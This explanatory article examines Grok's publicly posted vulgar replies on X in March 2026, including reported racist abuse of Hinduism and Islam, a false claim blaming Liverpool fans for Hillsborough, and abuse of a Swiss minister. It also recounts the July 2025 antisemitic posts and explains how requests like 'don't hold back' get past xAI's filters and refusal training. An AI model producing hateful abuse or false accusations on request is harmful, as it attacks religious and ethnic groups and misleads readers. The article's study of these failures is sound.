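# Grok's vulgar posts about Hinduism and Islam on X in March 2026

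## Grok on X and the events of March 2026

In early March 2026, users of the social platform X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, for "vulgar" comments with no holds barred, and Grok replied publicly. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026), published by the British broadcaster Sky News on 8 March, reported that the replies included profane, racist attacks on Islam and Hinduism, and a false claim that Liverpool supporters had caused the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". The posts that Sky News had flagged to X disappeared. Two days later, an anonymous user got Grok to insult a Swiss minister, who filed a criminal complaint. Governments had already confronted Elon Musk's companies over antisemitic posts by Grok in July 2025 and over sexualised images in January 2026.

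### Grok, xAI and X

Grok is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which word or symbol is likely to come next. It writes an answer by predicting one word or symbol after another. On a help page, X describes Grok as an assistant with "a twist of humor and a dash of rebellion" and says it can search public X posts and the web before replying. Musk started xAI, the company that makes Grok, in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He had bought X, then called Twitter, in 2022.

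By March 2026, Grok and X both belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. xAI had bought X a year earlier, and SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI. Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, that the deal combined the chatbot, the social network and the Starlink satellite service in one company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, puts SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. Most of Musk's public case for the merger concerned data centres in orbit, but the statement quoted in SpaceDaily's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) also described X as "the world's foremost real-time information and free speech platform".

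Social networks usually have to answer for what other people post. In this case, a single corporate group built Grok, ran the account that published its output, and owned X.

It was also a company in some disorder. By 1 April all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left, and Musk had conceded the month before that the company was "not built right the first time around", according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). The departures may have had nothing to do with the vulgar posts, but this was the company that had to deal with them. (It has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. In March it was still xAI.)

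### A chatbot that answers in public

Most people use chatbots in private, where nobody else sees the exchange unless the user shares it. Grok offers that too, but since March 2025 it has also replied publicly on X. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, published the week the feature appeared, described how users can tag Grok in a post and get a reply there.

To ask Grok something on X, a user writes a post containing "@grok" and a request, usually underneath somebody else's post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 79.8% of requests came as replies in an existing conversation. The model produces an answer, drawing on the surrounding discussion, and Grok's reply account, @grok, publishes it in the same thread, where anyone can read it, repost it or take a screenshot. Answers can arrive within seconds, so an employee probably could not read them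 first.

In a private chat, only the person who asks for an insulting joke about a religion sees it. In a thread on X, believers may see it too, and the user may have tagged Grok under a believer's post for exactly that reason. The abuse also appears under the name of the company's product, while the request appears under the user's name or an anonymous screen name.

In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts asking Grok for a response in the last seven days of August 2025, shortly after xAI had opened the feature to all users, with tighter limits for those who do not pay. Over the next three months, Grok replied to about 62% of requests, and half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. An offensive reply is therefore unlikely to reach a large audience unless someone reposts it or shares a screenshot.

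Harris noticed that Grok didn't answer some requests for "vulgar" comments, and took this as a possible sign that someone had programmed it to ignore certain words. Harris may be right, but Grok had answered only 62% of all requests months earlier, so silence alone is weak evidence of a new block.

Few ordinary requests to Grok were abusive. Bobek and her co-authors sorted 169,137 pairs of requests and replies, from 7 March to 28 May 2025, by what the user seemed to want. Requests for information made up 36.6%, requests to verify a claim 17.8%, humour 9.9% and harassment 0.4%. If the harassment share had been the same in the last week of August, users would have made roughly 28,000 harassing requests that week.

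That figure is rough and may well be too low. Bobek and colleagues had to leave out any pair in which a post was no longer available, and much of the worst material has presumably been deleted. They also used a language model to assign the categories. It agreed fairly well with human annotators overall, but this category is so rare that a modest number of misread jokes would change the figure. The boundary between categories is also unclear. Their examples of humour include a user asking Grok to "roast me" (make fun of them), and a request to roast a religion could plausibly fit either category.

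### Prompt, system prompt and safeguard

A prompt is the text a user gives a chatbot to answer. If a user tags Grok and asks for a short birthday poem for a colleague called Sam, that request is the prompt.

Before the user's prompt, the model receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company that the user ordinarily does not see. For the birthday poem, these might be to keep replies short and to write in the language of the request. Both instructions would shape the poem, even though the user asked for neither. Changing the system prompt can alter the replies to every user at once, without retraining the model.

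A safeguard is any training, instruction or filter meant to stop a model from producing or publishing harmful text. Suppose the user also asks for the poem to include Sam's home address. The company might have trained the model to decline such requests, written a line about private addresses into the system prompt, or set up a separate filter that checks the finished poem and holds it back. These safeguards work at different moments and can fail separately, so when a harmful reply appears in public, readers can't tell from the reply alone which of them failed or whether the company had put them in place.

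### How Musk and xAI sold Grok

From the start, xAI advertised Grok as the chatbot that would say what others would not. Its announcement on 4 November 2023 promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and told people who hate humour not to use it (Fortune, 2023). TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X's AI Tool Grok, a 'Rebellious' Rival to ChatGPT* quoted the launch claim that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Musk had argued earlier that year that a politically correct AI would be dangerous, and he presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" competitors.

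The company promoted Grok partly on its ability to use crude language on request. In an early sample shared by an X employee, Grok was asked when it is appropriate to listen to Christmas music and gave a deliberately vulgar answer aimed at people who object to carols. The users who asked for vulgarity in March 2026 were requesting a tone the company had already publicised, in posts about football disasters and religions.

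The Next Web goes further and writes that Grok has had fewer restrictions than its competitors "by deliberate design", which Musk has marketed as a commitment to free expression. The marketing is easy to document, but tests are needed to show how well it describes the software, because a company can promise rebellion and still train its model to refuse a great deal. xAI did not promise abuse of religious groups in its launch material, but it did use its slogans to invite people to find out how far Grok would go.

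### The days in March

Requests for "vulgar" comments had been spreading on X for some days before the first weekend of the month was over. The main events then followed quickly:

- 7 March, a Saturday: Musk posted on X that "Only Grok speaks the truth." Over that weekend football fans were prompting Grok to roast rival clubs, according to Social Media Today, which cites the sports outlet The Athletic.
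- 8 March: Sky News published its analysis of Grok's public replies, including those about Islam and Hinduism, together with the British government's condemnation. In a video on X, Harris said that the platform's safety teams were urgently investigating.
- 9 March: the Indian magazine Business Today (2026) covered the investigation and wrote that several X users had flagged offensive replies with screenshots.
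- 10 March: an anonymous user asked Grok to roast Karin Keller-Sutter, Switzerland's finance minister and its president in 2025. Grok produced a string of misogynistic abuse. She filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown on 20 March.

Keller-Sutter's case belongs to the same series of events, although it has nothing to do with religion. The request had the same form, Grok replied from the same public account, and the reply came two days after the British government condemned such posts.

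### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everything reported about the posts on religion comes from Sky News. Harris describes them in a single sentence, as highly offensive replies with profanities about Islam and Hinduism that disparaged the religions "with racist vitriol". He does not quote or count them, or explain how Sky News chose the replies it examined. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, a version of the same story, covers the football posts but does not mention the ones about religion.

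Other outlets repeat one analysis, so they add less evidence than their number suggests. ARY News' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) is a Reuters story that attributes the investigation to Sky News. Reuters could not immediately verify Harris's video, and X and xAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, carries an AI-generated summary. Elliott's *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, written for the London radio station LBC, describes "streams" of public posts about the two religions, but its wording is so close to Harris's that it is hard to count as a separate examination of the evidence.

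There are still decent reasons to believe the exchanges took place. Posts that Sky News flagged were later gone, so there had been something to delete. Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X about replies from the same trend, which makes the football posts considerably better attested than the religious ones. Grok's reply account also posted that it had written such things "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts", as MyJoyOnline quotes it. That supports the claim that the exchanges took place, but it is poor evidence of why, since a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is also generated text.

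Only users' screenshots remain. A screenshot can omit the request that produced a reply or the earlier posts in the thread, and anyone with an image editor can forge one. Screenshots often can't be checked against the original posts, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. In 2025, Mei and colleagues could retrieve 85% of their sample of Grok's replies after only 48 hours. Some of the rest had been deleted, and in most of those cases the user's request was gone too.

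## What users asked for and what Grok posted

### The vulgar roast

Musk had recommended vulgar roasts before they became a trend on X. *The Worst Type of “Prompt & Pray” Use Case*, by thinkingaides, describes a clip, picked up by a WIRED writer, in which Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an "epic vulgar roast" from Grok's Unhinged Mode, a deliberately crude setting, would make people laugh at a party. Users on X could pick any person or group as the target, whereas the target at a party is in the room and has probably gone along with the joke.

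In a later exchange, asking Grok for vulgarity changed its tone a good deal but its content very little. At the end of August 2026, Musk asked Grok to roast the singer Billie Eilish for criticising capitalism while selling perfume. PinkNews' *Elon Musk publicly asks Grok for ‘vulgar’ roast of Billie Eilish* (2026) printed both his requests and Grok's replies. The first reply was three dry sentences about inconsistency. Musk called it "boring" and asked for something longer, wittier and "at least a little vulgar", and Grok made much the same argument with a swear word and a joke about smell. But this was a mild request about one person's conduct. In March, users told Grok not to hold back, and some of the replies contained false claims about how people had died.

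Musk's own requests for roasts and for pictures of women in bikinis drew millions of views, according to Ars Technica's *Musk loves Grok’s “roasts.” Swiss official sues in attempt to neuter them* (2026). Users who made similar requests could reasonably think that the platform's owner approved. The article also reports that Grok's user base doubled after the vulgar roasts went viral. It gives no underlying figures, and the scandal over sexualised images had also attracted users, so the roasts may account for only part of the growth.

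A roast usually targets a person. The Swiss news site watson.ch described the trend as users' latest gimmick for getting Grok to insult somebody crudely, in an article collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1437*. Users probably began with individuals and then moved on to religions and football clubs, but no published post confirms this order, and nobody has dated the first request about a religion. Users also kept requesting roasts of individuals, including Keller-Sutter, after Sky News reported the posts about religion.

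### The posts about Hinduism and Islam

Harris mentions these posts in one sentence. He refers to "replies", so Sky News saw at least two. They were online before 14:40 on Sunday 8 March, the time printed on his article, and he describes them as part of a trend of "recent days". He gives no author, date or view count for any of them, and doesn't say what the users had asked for beyond vulgarity.

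He also does not give the language of the replies. Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026) reports that the user who targeted Keller-Sutter wrote to Grok in German, so the trend was not confined to English. A British newsroom could easily have missed replies in Hindi or Urdu, and there may have been many more posts about the two religions than Sky News found.

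The motive for the requests is also unknown. The part of the trend involving Celtic supporters suggests that members of rival groups may have used Grok to insult each other, and Hindu and Muslim users might have done the same. Someone might instead have wanted to see whether Grok would treat the two religions alike, or might have disliked both.

Other outlets slightly reworded Harris's sentence, and some of their versions contain more than he reported. LatestLY, an Indian news site, wrote of "vulgar tirades" against Hinduism and Islam, which suggests long posts, but Harris doesn't mention length. Asia Business Daily's *After Mocking Islam and Hinduism, Grok Ridicules the Hillsborough Disaster*, a Korean report based on Yonhap news agency coverage, says Grok targeted religions "including" those two, which suggests there were others. It also describes the controversy as spreading from religion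 to football. That order may only reflect the order of paragraphs in Harris's article, since he reported both kinds of post together.

LatestLY rated the reliability of its own story three out of five, which seems about right. The rating means the story is believable but needs further research, and LatestLY chose it because Sky News backed the story but no official source had confirmed it.

Harris describes an analysis of Grok's public responses and a trend among users, and never mentions writing a prompt. But Moyosore (2026), in *X Investigates Grok AI*, writes that Harris himself tried using Grok in ways likely to produce extreme replies. If that were correct, some of the posts might have been a journalist's test, and very few ordinary users might have asked for abuse of religions. Moyosore also writes that X announced an investigation, whereas Reuters had only Harris's word for it and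 no answer from the company. The claim about Harris is probably a loose paraphrase.

At least two newsrooms besides Sky worked on the football posts, while every traceable account of the religious posts leads back to Harris, with one possible exception in India. At 13:36 that Sunday, JOE (2026), a British website, was already reporting Liverpool's complaint, citing articles in The Athletic and the Daily Mail, and did not mention religion. Vurley (2026), in *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts' regarding Hillsborough, Diogo Jota*, covered the football posts for GB News and credited the point about Islam and Hinduism to Sky.

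Some of the evidence that seems to confirm the religious posts may be about football posts instead. Harris does not say which posts X deleted after Sky News flagged them. Grok's reply that users had asked for vulgar roasts "on specific topics" also mentioned removals after complaints, and the known complainants were football clubs. Neither the deletions nor Grok's reply shows that anyone complained about or deleted a post on Hinduism or Islam.

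It is also unclear which posts the British government was condemning. Harris quotes the words "sickening and irresponsible" directly after his sentence on the two religions, but the BBC's *Clubs complain to X about 'sickening' Grok posts* presents the same statement as a response to the posts about football disasters and the death of a Liverpool player. The spokesperson said only "these posts". Officials may have seen the abuse of Islam and Hinduism before they commented, or they may have been answering questions about Hillsborough.

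### Belief, believers and race

If a user asks Grok to be crude about a religion, it could insult the religion's beliefs by mocking a god, a prophet or a holy book. It could also insult believers by calling them stupid or dirty. Or it could attack people for their skin colour, ancestry or country of origin, which is racial abuse and also affects people of the same background who don't share the religion. One short reply could easily do all three, but the differences matter because many people who would defend a rude joke about a doctrine would not defend a slur against people.

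Harris writes that the replies disparaged "the religions", which most directly suggests an insult to belief, but his phrase "racist vitriol" also suggests racial abuse. Without the text of the replies, readers have only his judgement that they were racist. Grok may have attached ethnic slurs to the religions, which would be easy to do because most Hindus are of South Asian descent. Or Harris may have used "racist" to mean hostility to a religious community, as many people do when they talk about hatred of Muslims.

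The evidence that Grok insulted believers is weaker still. Greenberg, in *Grok Generating Vulgar Posts and Targeting UK Football in New Trend*, writes that the remarks were aimed particularly at Muslims and Hindus, but Greenberg was summarising the Sky News analysis, which names the religions and not their followers. Grok appears to have insulted both religions, probably in racist terms. It is reasonable to guess that it also insulted their followers, because a profane and racist attack on a religion would be likely to include them.

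None of these reports names an ethnic group that Grok abused, yet nearly all of them use the word "racist", and it has come to be applied to different sets of posts. *X probes offensive posts by xAI’s Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (Khanna, 2026), the full Reuters story, quotes Harris's video on "hate-filled, racist posts" and mentions no religion or ethnic group. The OECD's incident database has two entries. One summarizes the racist posts without identifying their targets. The other, *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (OECD, 2026), applies "hate-filled, racist" to the posts about football disasters, so a reader could conclude that Grok's racist posts were about Liverpool. Neither summary mentions Islam or Hinduism.

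### The screenshots and the "traffic incidents"

Business Today may be the exception. It wrote that users, some with screenshots, had pointed out offensive posts about religion and football fans. It cites Sky News by way of Reuters, but the Reuters story does not mention religion, so the magazine must have got that detail either from Harris's article or from the users themselves. If it came from the users, then people outside Sky News had seen the posts about religion and kept copies. That would be the only independent sighting so far, but it is weak evidence because Business Today neither reproduces nor quotes the screenshots.

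The same sentence includes a claim that Grok made racially insensitive remarks "about traffic incidents". No other report discussed here mentions such remarks. "Traffic" may be a slip for "tragic", since the article soon turns to "major tragedies" linked to Liverpool and Manchester United. Or the writer may have been thinking of Diogo Jota, the Liverpool forward who died in a car crash with his brother in the summer of 2025. Under either explanation, the remarks would be the football posts again, though neither explains what was racial about them. Grok may also have written racist jokes about road accidents, but the only evidence in these reports is this one unexplained phrase.

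### The football posts

Reporters described the football posts in much more detail. JOE reported that on the evening of Saturday 7 March, Grok answered a request for a vulgar post about Liverpool's fans that named Hillsborough and Heysel, the 1985 stadium disaster in Brussels. Its reply contained the false claim about Hillsborough, where 97 people died; the 2016 inquests had cleared the supporters. Empire of the Kop (2026), a Liverpool fan site quoting The Athletic, mentions another request for abuse about Jota's death. That Saturday a user also asked for a post about Manchester United's fans and told Grok to "really try and offend them", according to Yardbarker, and Grok replied with a post about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people. A Celtic-branded account asked for vulgarity about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, and Harris found that Grok had blamed Rangers for the 1971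 Ibrox stadium disaster, in which 66 people died. Sports Illustrated reported that X took the posts down on the Sunday, but some were still visible the next day, according to Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*.

Set side by side, the published details look like this:

| Target | Published wording of the request | Date of the reply | Who asked | Known complaint to X |
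|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinduism and Islam | Only "vulgar" | On or before 8 March | Unknown | Unclear; Sky News flagged some posts |
| Liverpool | A full sentence | Evening of 7 March | An X user | Liverpool |
| Manchester United | A few words | Probably 7 March | An X user | Manchester United |
| Rangers | "don't hold back" | On or before 8 March | A Celtic-branded account | None reported; the club knew of the posts |

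The wording of the requests matters because it helps to show where the worst material came from. The user who asked about Liverpool named the disasters, so Grok was following an instruction to be vile about them. The user who asked about Manchester United's fans, as far as the published words go, asked only for offence, and Grok seems to have come up with Munich by itself. (Other users did ask about Munich outright, according to Yardbarker, so the published words may be incomplete.)

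Nobody has published the request behind Grok's posts about Hinduism and Islam. A user may have asked for racism, or may have asked only for a rude joke about a religion, with Grok adding the racism without being told to. The second case would be considerably worse for xAI, because a user who wanted irreverence could then set off racial abuse by accident. Only a screenshot that included the request could show which happened.

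### Why the posts about religion drew less coverage

News outlets were interested in the posts about religion. Asia Business Daily put the two religions at the front of its headline, and both LatestLY and TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* mentioned them before football. But TechRadar's examples were Hillsborough and Munich, probably because it had no others to describe. Sky News had published no example of the religious posts, while The Athletic had published a football request in full.

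The football story also involved people who could complain and be quoted. Liverpool and Manchester United have press offices, and Ian Byrne, a Liverpool MP who was at Hillsborough on the day of the disaster, told the BBC that he was "deeply horrified". No single organisation speaks for all Hindus or all Muslims, and none of these reports quotes a Hindu or Muslim organisation or believer. It isn't clear that any reporter asked one.

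Grok's claim about Hillsborough was false, and a journalist could show that in one line by citing the inquests. Profanity about a god can't be refuted this way, so an editor who wanted to show readers how bad the religious posts were would have had to print some of the abuse. Many editors would refuse, both out of decency and to avoid spreading it further, which leaves readers to take the description on trust.

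The way the news travelled probably widened the gap. Harris is a sports correspondent, and most of his article concerns football. Reuters then cut it to a few paragraphs about "racist and offensive" posts, and ARY News, a Pakistani broadcaster, ran that wire story. Readers in Pakistan who saw only that story would not have learned that Islam was one of the targets. The Saudi newspaper Okaz took its account from the Daily Mail and led with Liverpool's complaint about Hillsborough, Jota and Munich.

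## How a request for vulgarity became a public attack on a religion

The requests for the posts about Islam and Hinduism went through the same software as any other post that tags Grok, regardless of who sent them. xAI has partly explained how that software works, mostly in the safety documents it issues with new models and in its accounts of past failures, and the rest is inference.

### From the tag to the reply

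When a user tags @grok, software that xAI calls an input filter can check the request before the model reads it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, a safety summary from November 2025, gives examples of what the company's filters reject, such as requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The filters may cover other categories, but xAI doesn't mention abuse of religious or ethnic groups. It also doesn't disclose whether the reply account on X has the same filters as the Grok apps. xAI could easily make an input filter block the word "vulgar", but users would soon find a synonym.

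The system then assembles the model's input, which includes the request, the system prompt and at least part of the thread. xAI confirmed the thread's inclusion in July 2025 by blaming earlier posts in conversations for what Grok had written. Bobek and colleagues found that users tag Grok a median of 5.18 hours after a conversation begins, so the thread is often well under way by then. Someone who tags Grok under a quarrel between Hindus and Muslims is therefore probably also giving the model the quarrel, including its insults. xAI has not disclosed how many earlier posts the model receives, or whether the model is instructed to treat them as other people's words rather than as an example to follow.

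Grok may also search X and the web before it answers, which can bring abuse back into the material it reads. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of one such case. The company explained that Grok 4, then its newest model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". In the first week of March 2026, a search for vulgar posts about a religion could also have turned up Grok's own earlier replies, though nobody has shown that it did. xAI could keep abusive posts out of the material the model reads, but this would be awkward for a tool that people use to find out what a thread is about.

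Next the model writes the reply. The safeguard at this stage is refusal training, in which the company shows the model requests with suitable answers and then rewards it for declining some requests and answering others. The company decides which requests the model should decline. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, describes training Grok to turn down requests that show "a clear intent to violate the law" while still answering those that are merely sensitive or controversial. The summary for Grok 4.1 has almost the same sentence. Insulting a religion is legal in the United States, where xAI is based, as is most racist abuse, so a model that had learned this policy perfectly could still write either.

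After Grok writes a reply, a second program could check it and block it, but it is unclear whether xAI uses one. On 8 July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic comments, the company announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). This suggests a filter on Grok's output, but it could also mean a change to the system prompt or a temporary halt to replies. In its safety documents for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, xAI describes filters on what users send but none on what Grok writes. In April 2026, it still listed "real-time safety monitoring" among the measures it was exploring.

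Grok's replies can be checked automatically. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected almost 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a publicly available program that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, none as an attack on identity.

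That zero can't accurately describe Grok in 2025, because the period includes the antisemitic posts of July. The researchers warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them, and they sampled fewer conversations in July than in most other months. Detoxify may also have missed some identity attacks, in which case a filter built on it would have let them through.

Finally, @grok posts the reply, which is often shorter than 450 characters, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. After that, the company can only limit the damage, by deleting the post or freezing the account.

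### Why a request about tone changes the content

A language model continues a text in whatever way its training has made likely. When a prompt contains both the word "vulgar" and the name of a religion, the two together steer the model towards the kind of passage containing both in its training data. A person asked to be vulgar can take an opinion they already hold and then add swear words, but a language model doesn't work in these two stages.

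People who write crudely about Hinduism are a narrower group than those who write politely about it, and many of them hate Hindus. Crude writing about a religion therefore often contains slurs and old accusations, and a model asked to be vulgar is likely to reproduce them. TechRadar similarly says that a user who pushes a model towards the rougher parts of the internet may get back the language the model learned there.

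The phrase "don't hold back", from the request about Rangers, probably makes this worse. An ordinary answer about a religion contains many qualifications, such as that believers disagree among themselves or that a practice is rare. A user who asks Grok not to hold back is asking it to leave those qualifications out.

This account fits how language models work, but nobody has tested it on the March posts. xAI describes its training text only as public internet data, data from other companies, data from users or contractors, and data it generates itself. It filters this text for quality and safety but doesn't publish how much abuse of religions remains.

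Grok can change its tone without changing the content. Migliarini and colleagues read all 366 flagged replies and found that users had often told Grok to play a character, or had sworn at it and got swearing back. In one exchange, a user asked Grok to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal, with curse words, in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg. The result was profane but still a message of condolence. In another, a user abused Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and got a profane but factual explanation about muscle proteins.

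One user had given Grok a message to translate, and the other had asked it a question with a factual answer. A request for a roast supplies only a target, so the model has to come up with the content of the insult as well as the wording, and it draws both from the same source.

Training can teach a model to be vulgar without demeaning a group. xAI could show the model many crude jokes, some that demean a group and some that don't, and reward it for writing only the second kind. xAI describes a suitable procedure, reinforcement learning on both benign and harmful requests "to improve the refusal boundary". But training a model to refuse only requests that involve breaking the law would not teach it to tell irreverence from racism.

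### A mayor, a superstition and the people of an island

Suppose a user sends the request "Be as crude as you like about this, and don't hold back" three times, changing only the target.

The first target is a mayor who promised the town a bridge but built a swimming pool at home. However vulgar Grok's joke about the pool is, readers who find it tasteless will still see that it is about a public official's conduct.

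Next the user picks the belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The target is now an idea, and the model can joke crudely that a mirror has no way of keeping count. It is easy to go from that to calling everyone who avoids broken mirrors an idiot. Plenty of writing about superstition does so, and a model might well do the same.

The user's last target is the people of a neighbouring island. They share no decision or belief that a joke could mock, so a model has little to use except the stereotype that islanders are dirty, stupid or thieves. If it fully obeys the request, it will write abuse of an ethnic group, even though the user changed only the target and never asked for racism.

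A religion includes both doctrines and the people who follow them, and "Be vulgar about Hinduism" doesn't specify which the user means. A careful model could mock only a doctrine or ask what the user wanted. If Sky News described the posts accurately, Grok attacked the people, or at least their race.

A roast of the mayor could also turn abusive. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss minister, is a politician with a long public record, and Grok still produced abuse about her sex. When Musk asked for a roast of Billie Eilish, he supplied the criticism himself, and Grok's reply kept to it. The result depends on the target and on whether the user gives the model material to use.

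### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok had attacked a religious and ethnic group on X before. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved the chatbot "significantly". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reports that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that runs before a request reaches the model. The next day, @grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

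xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July. The faulty code was live for 16 hours, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, so it presumably came out at around 3 p.m. The company froze Grok's account on X that evening, though people could still use the chatbot in private.

To find the cause, the company ran what engineers call ablations, which means taking parts out one at a time and seeing whether the fault disappears. It blamed three lines of instructions, which Willison reproduced:

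- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect these in its response.
- A third asked it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already drawn out of it, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". The company singled out the instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, its paraphrase of the second line. It said this instruction made Grok match the earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. xAI had therefore concluded, eight months before the vulgar roasts, that an instruction about tone could lead Grok to produce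 hate speech.

In its apology, posted late on Friday 11 July, the company blamed "deprecated code", old code that should no longer have been in use. It said it had removed this code and "refactored", or reorganised, "the entire system" to prevent further abuse. It fixed the surname problem separately a few days later. Willison found a new line in the system prompt instructing Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

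xAI had insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk disagreed. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the model after its main training, before the company adds instructions. If Musk was right, deleting three lines removed the trigger but left the hateful material in the model. He expected the next foundation model to be much better, but xAI has published nothing that shows whether it was.

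In July 2025 the instruction to match a hostile tone came from xAI, whereas in March 2026 users openly asked Grok for hostility. A fix that stops Grok from picking up abuse from a thread would not necessarily stop it from following a direct request for abuse, and nothing xAI disclosed in 2025 was clearly meant to prevent that.

### The published instructions

xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated replies. According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, the company promised to keep publishing them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first batch told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical".

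The GitHub page of SpaceXAI, xAI's later name, shows that the company last updated its published collection of instructions on 18 November 2025, one day after the safety summary for Grok 4.1. The public therefore can't confirm which instructions the reply account had in March 2026. Either @grok was running on instructions almost four months old, or xAI had changed them without publishing the change. The second seems likelier because the company revises the product so often.

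xAI's published prompts have not always matched the ones Grok used. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for the July posts, appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. Even a complete collection of the published prompts for March 2026 might therefore lack the line that led to the vulgar posts.

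*Grok 4.1 Beta*, a page on a documentation site, contains an unofficial copy of a later prompt. The copy includes a rule that Grok has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions specify them. It also has a rule against generating images that promote hate speech, but no matching rule for text. If @grok had similar instructions in March, users who asked for offensive content were asking for something xAI had expressly allowed.

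The copy is weak evidence, though. The page dates Grok 4.1 to late 2024 or early 2025, but the model came out in November 2025. The page also does not show that the reply account used this prompt.

xAI has also written instructions that ask for extreme speech on purpose. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes prompts that Grok's website revealed by accident, for characters that users can choose to talk to. One begins by giving Grok "an ELEVATED and WILD voice" and tells it that it is "a crazy conspiracist". No report links these characters to the replies on X. But a user in a thread can get a similar effect by describing a character in the request, which is the first of the two patterns that Migliarini and colleagues found.

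### Grok 4.20

By 3 March 2026, days before Sky News published its analysis, xAI had released Grok 4.20 Beta 2. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists better instruction-following first among the improvements, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, a product page for the finished model, advertises "strict prompt adherence". This change may help explain why users found within the week that Grok would be as vulgar as they asked, but the timing alone does not establish a link.

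xAI's own tests give that idea only partial support. The company used an automated program to put its models into scenarios that pushed them towards harmful behaviour, and recorded how often each model went along:

| Test of cooperation with misuse | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| With a system prompt that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

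Grok 4.20 was harder to misuse than Grok 4.1 in ordinary chat, but it did worse when the system prompt encouraged misuse. xAI calls this a side effect of following system prompts better. If the change of model contributed to the March posts, these figures suggest it did so through permissive instructions from xAI more than through anything users typed. But the scenarios did not include requests for vulgar roasts, so the results may not apply to the posts.

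Another of xAI's tests is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only what the company's safety policy forbids. On several thousand requests that break the policy, Grok 4.20 gave a forbidden answer at a rate of 0.00. If the policy permits crude insults to a religion, a model could write them without affecting its score.

The requests in that test were in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, but not Hindi, which xAI lists among the languages Grok 4.20 supports. In the summary for Grok 4.1, xAI admitted that an error had limited the results in its earlier summaries to English prompts. Neither document shows how reliably Grok refuses harmful requests in Hindi, the main language of northern India.

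According to Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning*, the finished model was less safe than the other models Microsoft had evaluated for the same service, with a higher risk of hateful content. This finding applies to the version Microsoft sells access to on its cloud, without whatever instructions and filters X adds.

None of this establishes which model wrote the posts. According to xAI's document, Grok 4.20 was running on x.com by April, but that could be referring to the site's private Grok chat, and xAI doesn't say when the reply account switched to the new model. Someone could have tested the connection in March by sending identical requests to Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 under the same system prompt. No such comparison has appeared, so it's unclear whether the timing is more than a coincidence.

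### Users, instructions, training and filters

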